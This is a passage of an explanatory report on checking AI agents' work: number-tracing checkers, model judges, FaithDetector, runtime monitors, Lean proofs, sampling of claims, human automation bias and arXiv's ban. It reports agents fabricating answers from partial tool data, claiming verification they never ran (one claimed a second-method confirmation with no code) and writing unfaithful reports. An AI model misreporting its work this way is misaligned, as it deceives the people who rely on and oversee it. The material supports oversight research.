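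### Looking at the data itself

A sound analysis of false data still gives a false result, and agents can miss signs of fabrication that a person would notice at once. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a manuscript and its data set. The data were fake, and every result ended in the same digit. They told the agents to give a low score for any serious problem.

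Only one of 16 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, noticed the pattern. The same model in another harness, Hermes Agent, found several smaller flaws but missed this one. This was one of 82 tasks, so it doesn't give a general rate, and newer models may do better. It does show that a long, detailed review can miss the most important problem.

Someone can check in a minute whether the final digits of a set of results look random by counting how often each digit appears. If the final digits of 20 results were random, the chance that all 20 would be the same would be about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>. Duplicate rows, impossible dates and a wrong number of participants are just as easy to look for.

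Some reported averages are also impossible. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right. The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers introduced in 2017 to check papers written by people, uses this idea. Human authors often report inconsistent numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that recalculated about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

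An odd pattern is a reason to ask how someone collected the data, not proof of fraud. For example, an instrument that records to the nearest half unit produces only zeros and fives as the last digit.

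## Using programs and other models as checkers

Agents can produce reports faster than anyone can trace their numbers and read the transcripts. Programs and other models can do some of the checking, but the meaning of a passed check depends on what the checker examined.

| Checker | What it examines | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The transcript, or files the agent saved | Whether a command ran, or a file's text reached the agent | Whether the agent's conclusion follows |
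| Claim tracer | The report's numbers and the agent's result files | Which saved result a number probably came from | A flaw in the experiment |
| Second model | The text it receives, usually the report and transcript | Whether a claim goes further than the evidence | Anything outside that text, and errors that sound plausible |
| Proof assistant | A mathematical statement and its proof, written as code | Whether the proof establishes the statement | Whether the paper makes the same statement |

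Programs that apply fixed rules are the cheapest checkers, and they give the same answer every time. Examples include urlhealth, which tests web addresses, and the program that measured coverage in OverclaimBench. A team could also require a test command after the last edit whenever an agent reports that all tests passed. That rule would have caught the agent that had only searched the test files, but not the agent that ran 225 tests and then pushed its work to the wrong repository.

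### Tracing a number to a result

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real results from the wrong run, so a program that only looks for the value will accept them. Their checker also compares the words around each number with the labels in the agent's files. It uses no language model and works like this:

1. Extract every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Keep the surrounding text or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
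2. List every number in the agent's result files, with its label. Ignore the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number that the agent wrote in prose is not evidence of a result.
3. Find the results that round to the reported number, leaving out large dumps of raw data.
4. Score how well each result's label fits the claim: score = shared words ÷ √(words in either × words in the claim's context).
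5. Repeat the scoring for ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" gave the value 0.8749. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The score was 0.38 and no decoy matched it, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

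Human labelers judged 211 reported results without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker had certified 85 of them, and the labelers found 78 of those traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%), meaning that the files supported the number as the paper described it. The sample deliberately included many certified results, whereas the checker would certify only about 23% of results in the papers as a whole.

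The word scores separate right sources from wrong ones. Adding them to a plain search for the value raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys guard against coincidental matches. The checker certified 18.9% of a set of deliberately false values without decoys and 1.3% with them.

### Why "not certified" does not mean false

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 results, but 80 of those 126 were traceable. Someone who treated every uncertified number as false would have been wrong about nearly two-thirds of them.

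Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right result but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words weakened the match. In six, nearby values had equally good labels. In the other 18, the checker ranked a different entry higher, often a line from a log.

In the invented comparison of retry policies, the checker can err in both directions. It finds no match for the correct average of 4.4%, because the agent never saved it. It can also accept the 3.4% that the report gives for heavy load, although that figure came from run 6, which was under normal load. Suppose the words around the claim are "heavy load new policy failed" and the file labels run 6 "normal load new policy failed". They share four words out of six, so the score is 4 ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.73. No decoy matches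 a saved result, and the checker certifies 3.4% as the heavy-load figure.

Certification is good evidence but not proof, and it doesn't show whether the experiment was sound. A person needs to look at any uncertified number. The checker will leave fewer numbers uncertified if the agent saves its averages and gives every result a full label.

### A model given the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the job to Claude Opus 5.5. It received what the human labelers had seen first: the labeling guide, the text around the number and the three best-matching results. They compared the methods on 129 results that had played no part in tuning, 94 of which were traceable:

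| Method | Results accepted | Traceable results among them |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 |
| Model | 102 | 91 |
| Checker and model both accept | 52 | 51 |

The checker and the model were each right about 89% of the time when they accepted a number. Of the 211 results, 53 were not traceable, and the model accepted 19 of these while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values taken from the wrong source. The two had similar error rates among the numbers they accepted because the model also accepted many more good ones.

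A likely reason is that a model can recognize the same quantity under a different name. This lets it accept true claims that share few words with their labels, but it can also lead it to accept a value from a similar experiment with a similar label. Exact words matter in result files, where two labels may differ only in whether they say "std" or "mean". When Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the word score with a measure of similarity in meaning, set to the same precision on the tuning data, the checker certified 21 results instead of 57.

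They recommend combining the two methods. The checker certifies what it can, the model sorts the remaining numbers, and a person reviews them. When the model accepted a number that the checker had not certified, it was right 80% of the time.

### Two judges, two pass rates

The benchmark those papers came from used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether each paper was an honest account of the agent's work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions, criteria and grading code. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them. Opus 5.5 passed five of those six and seven others, for a total of 12.

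Rerunning either judge would not have revealed the problem, because each gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria when it graded a paper more than once. The two judges' answers matched on about 82% of the criteria. A paper had to meet every integrity criterion to pass, so modest differences on individual criteria produced a large difference between the judges' pass rates.

Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward papers by Anthropic's own models. That could be favoritism, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different harnesses with different access to files, so the models may not fully explain their disagreements. Nobody resolved those disagreements by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, so a single model's verdict is safer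 for comparing agents than for deciding whether one paper is sound.

A judge can also approve a paper after checking very little of it. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, applied about 2.4 criteria per paper on traceable numbers, which probably covered a few headline results. It rated papers by Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the number checker certified 14% of the results in the Opus papers and 63% in the Sol papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the headline numbers in the Opus papers were right and many of the others were hard to trace, but have not tested this.

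Models seem to agree with each other more on narrower questions. In their study of broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort agents' runs by type of failure, and the models agreed on 67% of the runs. When the models compared the agent's final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94%.

### Reading a report against its transcript

FaithDetector, by Yang and colleagues, checks a coding agent's whole report, including claims without numbers. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the transcript up to that point, but not the user's later objections. The model's instructions draw on the types of false claim the researchers had found in SWE-chat sessions. FaithDetector picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the transcript, and returns a verdict with the evidence and reasons.

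For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labeled. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 289 | 78 | 79% |
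| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 91% |

Yang and colleagues summarize performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Each F1 score combines the share of claims of that kind that the checker finds with the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain request 80.42%, a gap of 12.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5).

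In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but the plain request did not. In another report, an agent said that installing a package had created a certain file. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, which normally creates the file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterward.

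The experiment doesn't show which part of FaithDetector made the difference. FaithDetector had a list of error types and a fixed answer format, while the plain request let the model mention whatever it noticed. Asking a checker for a verdict and evidence on every claim is easy to try. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. They present FaithDetector as an aid to reviewers, who should still look at the evidence.

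False alarms add up in a long report. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. If those errors are independent, a report with six faithful claims has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 40 has a 60% chance. Rejecting every report with a flag would discard many accurate ones.

### Checking an answer before the agent submits it

A checker can also send an answer back while the agent is still working. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that asked a model whether the agent had fabricated its answer. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model had no way to know the right answer, so they redesigned the monitor to rely on code wherever possible:

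1. A program picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none appears, the agent must revise its answer.
2. If the answer has no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For a sum, average or count, the program repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This comes before any rejection under step 1, because a correct total may not appear in the tool results.
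4. For the remaining answers, a model judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one asked.

After any tool error, a model also reviewed the agent's later steps and could send it advice. The results cover the same faulty-tool tasks as before:

| | No monitor | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
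| Fabricated answers when a tool returned partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped most when a fabrication conflicted with the transcript. It helped much less with partial data, the most common cause of fabrication. In 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, it never acted because it started only after an error message. Repeating the calculation doesn't help either, because if a tool returns half of a sales table, the agent and the monitor will get the same wrong total. A rule that compares the number of rows received with the number in the full table could catch the missing rows.

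This kind of oversight also has drawbacks. The monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents and made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents took about 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer fabricated answers but also fewer correct ones.

### Maps from claims to evidence

Some tools help a person find the evidence instead of giving a verdict. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside Codex and turns its transcript into a graph. Ordinary code copies the recorded messages, tool calls and results into the bottom layer without interpreting them. A model then groups them into pieces of work and phases, and adds labeled links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the report and follow the links back to the plot, the script and the original data.

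In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. Its first version passed a test. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and tested the safeguard separately. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behavior.

A model infers the links in LEDGER's graph, so they can be missing or wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible beside the graph. They present two demonstrations but don't report whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with LEDGER, so for now it is best treated as an index to a long transcript.

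Two other systems focus on protecting the record. *Soei* (2026) describes a log in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later code. The system also records a confidence level and the supporting events for each link it infers. *Assay* (2026) signs each entry with a key that the team can withhold from the agent. It can also block a code change that lacks fresh, reviewed evidence. Both systems make it harder to alter the record unnoticed, but the entries can still contain false claims.

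### Building a checker for your own transcripts

A team with hundreds of transcripts can build a scanner, which is a program or model prompt that looks for one pattern in all of them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to the whole process, from organizing the transcripts to using the results. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation group METR and other organizations wrote it. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* is a shorter version for users of its free scanning tool. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the agency contributed lessons to the guide from using such tools to find agents that cheat on tests.

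Suppose a team wants to find searches in which the agent received incomplete results and did not mention it. The central steps would be:

1. **Define the signal.** "Unreliable search" is too vague. A better definition is "a tool result was cut short, the agent never requested the rest, and the report does not mention it".
2. **Read samples.** Choose short and long transcripts, and both successes and failures. Note the different ways in which tools indicate missing output and agents describe it.
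3. **Build the scanner.** Use a fixed rule to find the cut-off results and a model to judge whether the report mentions them. Give the model examples of both answers, and have it explain its reasoning and cite the relevant message before giving a verdict.
4. **Validate it against human labels.** Someone labels a sample without seeing the scanner's verdicts. The sample must include transcripts that the scanner passed, or the team won't learn what it misses.

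Reading transcripts can change the question researchers ask. In a 2025 study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, UK AISI noticed that one model kept refusing tasks. A count of messages then showed that about 30% of this model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95% of its messages in those transcripts were refusals. Its low score on those tasks was therefore a poor measure of its ability.

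A keyword search may not be enough to find refusals. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but agents refused in many other ways. They replaced the search with a model that sorted transcripts into four categories. At first the model sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so they made the instructions clearer.

On 400 labeled transcripts, the new scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from other behavior. Most scanners will probably score lower, because refusals are usually explicit and a single researcher supplied the labels. After looking at the results, the team revised one definition and tested the scanner again on the same transcripts. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test. The guide names two different models as the scanner in this test, although it advises validating again whenever the model changes.

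### What a flag is worth

Validation shows how often a checker catches bad reports and how often it wrongly flags good ones. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common bad reports are. Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad reports and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows what happens with 2,000 reports if 37% are bad, as in the SWE-chat sample, and if only 5% are:

| | 37% of reports are bad | 5% of reports are bad |
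|---|---|---|
| Bad reports flagged | 666 of 740 | 90 of 100 |
| Good reports flagged | 63 of 1,260 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |
| Bad reports among those not flagged | 74 of 1,271 (5.8%) | 10 of 1,815 (0.6%) |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns. When bad reports are rare, there are so many good ones that a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than real catches. In general, if *b* is the share of reports that are bad, *c* the share of bad reports that the checker catches and *f* the share of good reports that it wrongly flags:

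share of flags that are right = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

FaithDetector's flags would also be less reliable if agents became more honest. About a fifth of the claims in its test were unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were right. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, 44% of its flags would be right.

The checker's error rates might change, because the false claims that better models still make could be harder to detect. A team that changes its agent should therefore label a new sample. It should also expect reviewers to lose patience with a checker whose flags are mostly wrong, even if the reports it passes are more reliable than before.

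### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of checker, the proof assistant, which is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written as code. Mathematicians' most popular proof assistant is Lean, which dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that a small core program checks each proof, and other programs can check it independently. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however confident the accompanying report sounds.

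On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Some of the results had no proof code that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned in its notes on the collection that these might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

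Lean rejects a proof if an error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, makes one of its steps invalid. But if the error is in the theorem statement, and the altered statement happens to be true, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong result, so someone must check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

For example, suppose a paper claims to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version might read:

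> For every even number *n* greater than 2, there are whole numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* + *q* = *n*, and *p* is prime or *q* is prime.

The paper's conjecture requires both *p* and *q* to be prime, but the formal version uses "or" instead of "and", so only one of them has to be. Letting *p* = 2 and *q* = *n* − 2 proves that version in one line. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the paper's conjecture would remain unproved.

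Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a formula copied from a paper can mean something different in the code. A definition can also be so strict that no object satisfies it, which makes any statement about all such objects vacuously true.

A reader who knows the subject can check for these problems without reading the whole proof:

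1. Translate the formal statement back into ordinary language before rereading the paper's version, then compare them.
2. Read every definition that the statement uses, and test each one on a simple example that should satisfy it and one that should not.
3. Use Lean's `#print axioms` command to list the assumptions behind the proof. This reveals any steps that the author left unproved and any extra assumptions that the author added.

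A formal proof may run to thousands of lines, while the theorem's statement takes up a few lines and its definitions a page. The reader only has to check the statement and definitions, but doing so requires understanding the intended theorem.

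## How much a person must check, and who answers for the result

Automatic checkers shorten the list of claims that need a person's attention, but someone still has to decide which ones to check and when to stop. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham argues in *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work* that agents have greatly reduced the effort of coding and data analysis, but have reduced the effort of verifying the results much less. Researchers therefore tend to produce more results and check a smaller share of them, so unchecked results accumulate as "verification debt".

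In a demonstration, Goldsmith-Pinkham asked Claude Code to measure how shares perform after a company first sells them to the public. He let Claude choose the method but specified the records it had to keep: a saved version of the code at every checkpoint, a log, a file explaining each decision, and a count of the companies dropped at each stage. About 25 minutes later, Claude reported that the shares had returned an average of 19.7% less than the market over three years, which fit the published research. Claude also claimed in the decisions file to have confirmed the result with a second method, but the folder contained no code or figure for it. When Goldsmith-Pinkham had Claude run that method, the estimate was −17.8%.

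The original estimate held up, but he could not have known that without the check. He points out that when research was slow to produce, people verified much of it as they worked. Now the code arrives finished, and the reviewer has to understand it afterward. Saved versions help because the reviewer can read one small change at a time instead of 800 lines at once.

### Which claims to check first

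Suppose an agent's report makes 132 claims and recommends deleting `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`. The team can find the claims that matter most by crossing out each one in turn and asking whether the recommendation still follows. If it doesn't, the recommendation depends on that claim.

Suppose 12 claims fail this test. The team should check all 12, even those that take the most work, because a single false one could overturn the recommendation. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is about 54% (0.95<sup>12</sup>).

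For the other 120, the team can weigh the harm of an error against the cost of looking for it. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *h* the hours that the error would waste, and *c* the hours that the check takes. For example, if a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check catches 80% of errors, and an error would waste 40 hours, the check saves an average of 1.6 hours. It is worth half an hour but not two. The inputs are guesses, so the formula is better for ranking claims than for settling close calls.

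| Claim | Harm if wrong | Cost of checking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the current release reads the setting | The program fails for customers | Hours | Check in full, because the conclusion rests on it |
| The new setting has the same default value | Requests time out too early | Minutes | Check in full, for the same reason |
| The new code is 12% faster | A false number in the release notes | An hour | Check it or leave it out of the notes |
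| A programmer added the setting in 2019 | Almost none | Minutes | Leave it to the sample |

Deleting a claim is often the cheapest option. If nobody needs the 12% figure, nobody has to verify it.

### What a random sample can show

The team can check a random sample of the remaining 120 claims. The table shows the chance that a sample contains at least one wrong claim:

| Wrong claims among the 120 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 40 | Sample of 60 |
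|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 56% | 75% |
| 6 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 12 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the chance of missing both errors. Checking 20 of the 120 claims leaves 100 unchecked. The chance that the first wrong claim is among those 100 is 100/120, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 99/119. Multiplying these gives a 69% chance of missing both, and so a 31% chance of catching at least one.

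A sample of 20 claims will usually expose a report with many errors but miss a couple of isolated ones. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two errors, the team would have to check 93 of the 120 claims, so it should check the 12 most important claims whether or not they fall in the sample.

A sample with no errors also leaves room for doubt. By the "rule of three", if *n* sampled claims are all correct, an error rate of up to about 3/*n* remains plausible. With 60 correct claims, that is 5%. The rule comes from finding the error rate *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

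(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The rule assumes the sample is a small part of the whole set. Here the team would have checked half of the 120 claims, so the limit is a little lower. By the same 5% standard, as many as four errors could remain, all of them in the unchecked half.

All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the chance of catching at least one error with a sample of 20 falls from 90% to 66% when 12 claims are wrong, and from 31% to 16% when two are.

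After the agent has finished, a program should draw the sample of claims to check, because people tend to pick easy ones. If the report mixes citations, calculations and statements about code, it makes sense to sample each kind separately, since their error rates may differ.

### When one error should lead to a full check

One error in a sample of 20 suggests about six among the 120 claims, but by the same 5% standard there could be as many as 24. The cause of the error is usually a better guide than this estimate:

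| Error | Next step |
|---|---|
| An isolated slip, such as a mistyped date | Correct it and sample another 20 claims |
| An error with a shared cause, such as a script that selected the wrong runs | Correct the cause, rerun the script and check every claim that depends on it |
| A claim of work that the agent did not do | Compare every claim about the agent's work with the transcript, and have the missing work done |
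| An error in a claim that the conclusion rests on | Withdraw the conclusion until someone has redone that part |

If a fault affects most of the report, rerunning the task may take less work than correcting claims one by one. The new report will need its own sample of claims to check, because the agent may make different mistakes the second time. The team should decide before sampling how many isolated errors would lead to a full check, so that it isn't tempted to explain those errors away.

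### How well people catch an agent's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

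The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The table shows how far they got:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Most participants checked, but often in ways that could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

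Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their solutions were correct. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions with an unfixed silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time would have gone into the repair.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain.

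A visible failure may also make people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the success rate for other work could be quite different from the overall 39%.

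A larger experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when the code runs, were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases.

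People may be better at checking work they know and care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, while all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Even so, 51% of respondents to a developer survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

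There is less evidence on fatigue. Dissanayake and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues (2026) linking repeated verification to fatigue, but the sessions in the Dissanayake study were too short to show what happens over a day of reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks and planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers still catch them. Both are sensible precautions, and planted errors would also give reviewers the kind of feedback that came before the improvement in the Python study.

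### Whether explanations and evidence help

A well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so it is worth checking whether an agent's reasons are consistent.

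Showing people the agent's steps has had disappointing results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the second, participants reviewing finished tasks recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

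The third study compared the agent's ordinary log with an improved display that linked the checklist to the log and screenshots. Participants' accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgments. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from their rejecting two fewer correct answers.

The new display cut the average time participants took to recognize a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The display may have contributed by putting a green check mark beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false.

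These experiments tested chatbot explanations and records of web browsing. They did not compare people who had a coding agent's transcript with people who had only its final report, so they don't show how much a transcript helps reviewers find errors. They do suggest that reviewers should decide, before reading the agent's summary, what evidence would expose a mistake.

### When checking costs more than delegation saves

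Delegating a job to an agent saves time only if the briefing, checking and repairs together take less time than doing the job unaided. Suppose an analysis would take a person six hours. Briefing the agent takes half an hour, reviewing its work takes four hours, and repairs take an average of one hour. The total is five and a half hours, so the person saves 30 minutes. If the review takes an hour longer, the person loses 30 minutes by delegating.

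Several studies suggest that checking AI output could add to a person's work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' mental workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to having to understand the code and check the AI at the same time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Being accountable also adds work, and one person interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described reading results line by line for that reason. False reports add repair time, which averaged almost 13 minutes per case in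 the SWE-chat sessions.

One reply is that nobody has to check everything. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents' code, which is a reason to choose which claims to check. People make mistakes too, so agents' work can only be compared fairly with human work that has been checked to the same standard.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. An agent might take an hour to find the line that causes a bug, and a programmer can confirm it in a minute. This is less true of a claim that a list is complete, because confirming that may take another full search.

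Time saved by using AI can go into checking its work. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that programmers with AI help finished the early stages sooner and had more time for verification. Of the 16 who let the AI write the program, 11 used the verification stage to examine the code themselves.

How much a person must check also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A team choosing an agent should therefore consider how easy it is to tell which answers need checking, as well as how often the agent is right.

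None of these studies timed the same research task both by hand and with an agent whose work was fully checked, so they don't show when delegating saves time. Delegation is probably most worthwhile when checking is quick or mistakes do little harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham expects better tools to make verification so routine that it no longer limits how much research people can do. For now, a team can record the hours it spends briefing the agent, reviewing its work and fixing mistakes on a few tasks, and compare them with the hours similar tasks take by hand.

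### Who is responsible

A second model can find real errors, but Goldsmith-Pinkham argues that a person must still approve the work. He cites a line from a 1970s IBM training manual saying that a computer can never be held accountable. Whoever signs or publishes a report answers for it, even if the transcript shows that the agent made the mistake.

Approval means little if the person giving it cannot judge the work. One participant in the Python study understood what the code was supposed to produce but not how all of it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Someone in that position should find a reviewer who understands the method, or say which parts nobody has judged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the output. A researcher facing a deadline, for example, has a reason to accept a convenient result.

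### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced on X that arXiv could ban authors for one year, 404 Media reported. The ban applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples included invented references, comments that the model had left in the text, and a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them.

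Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that the details came from this thread and Dietterich's interview with Nature, not from a formal page on arXiv's site. arXiv's written policy already made every author responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced.

In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat more flexible system to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. arXiv will sometimes require peer-reviewed work first, and it typically lifts that condition after three such papers. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. Co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed, but arXiv would not suspend thousands of people in a large collaboration because one member posted a bad paper.

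In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed arXiv's ban as a measure against paper mills and noted that authors can appeal. Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, questioned whether arXiv could enforce it. Based on the audit by Zhao and colleagues, he expects thousands of papers a year to contain invented references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, most authors would have little reason to change their behavior.

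Sigurðsson acknowledged that detection tools quickly go out of date as AI and its users adapt. He did not tell CERN Courier how many suspensions there had been, so his account does not show how often arXiv applies the rule.

The volume of submissions makes enforcement harder. According to Gault (2026), arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In October 2026 it limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 papers that month. The limit affects only the most prolific authors, so it would not stop growth from more people submitting.

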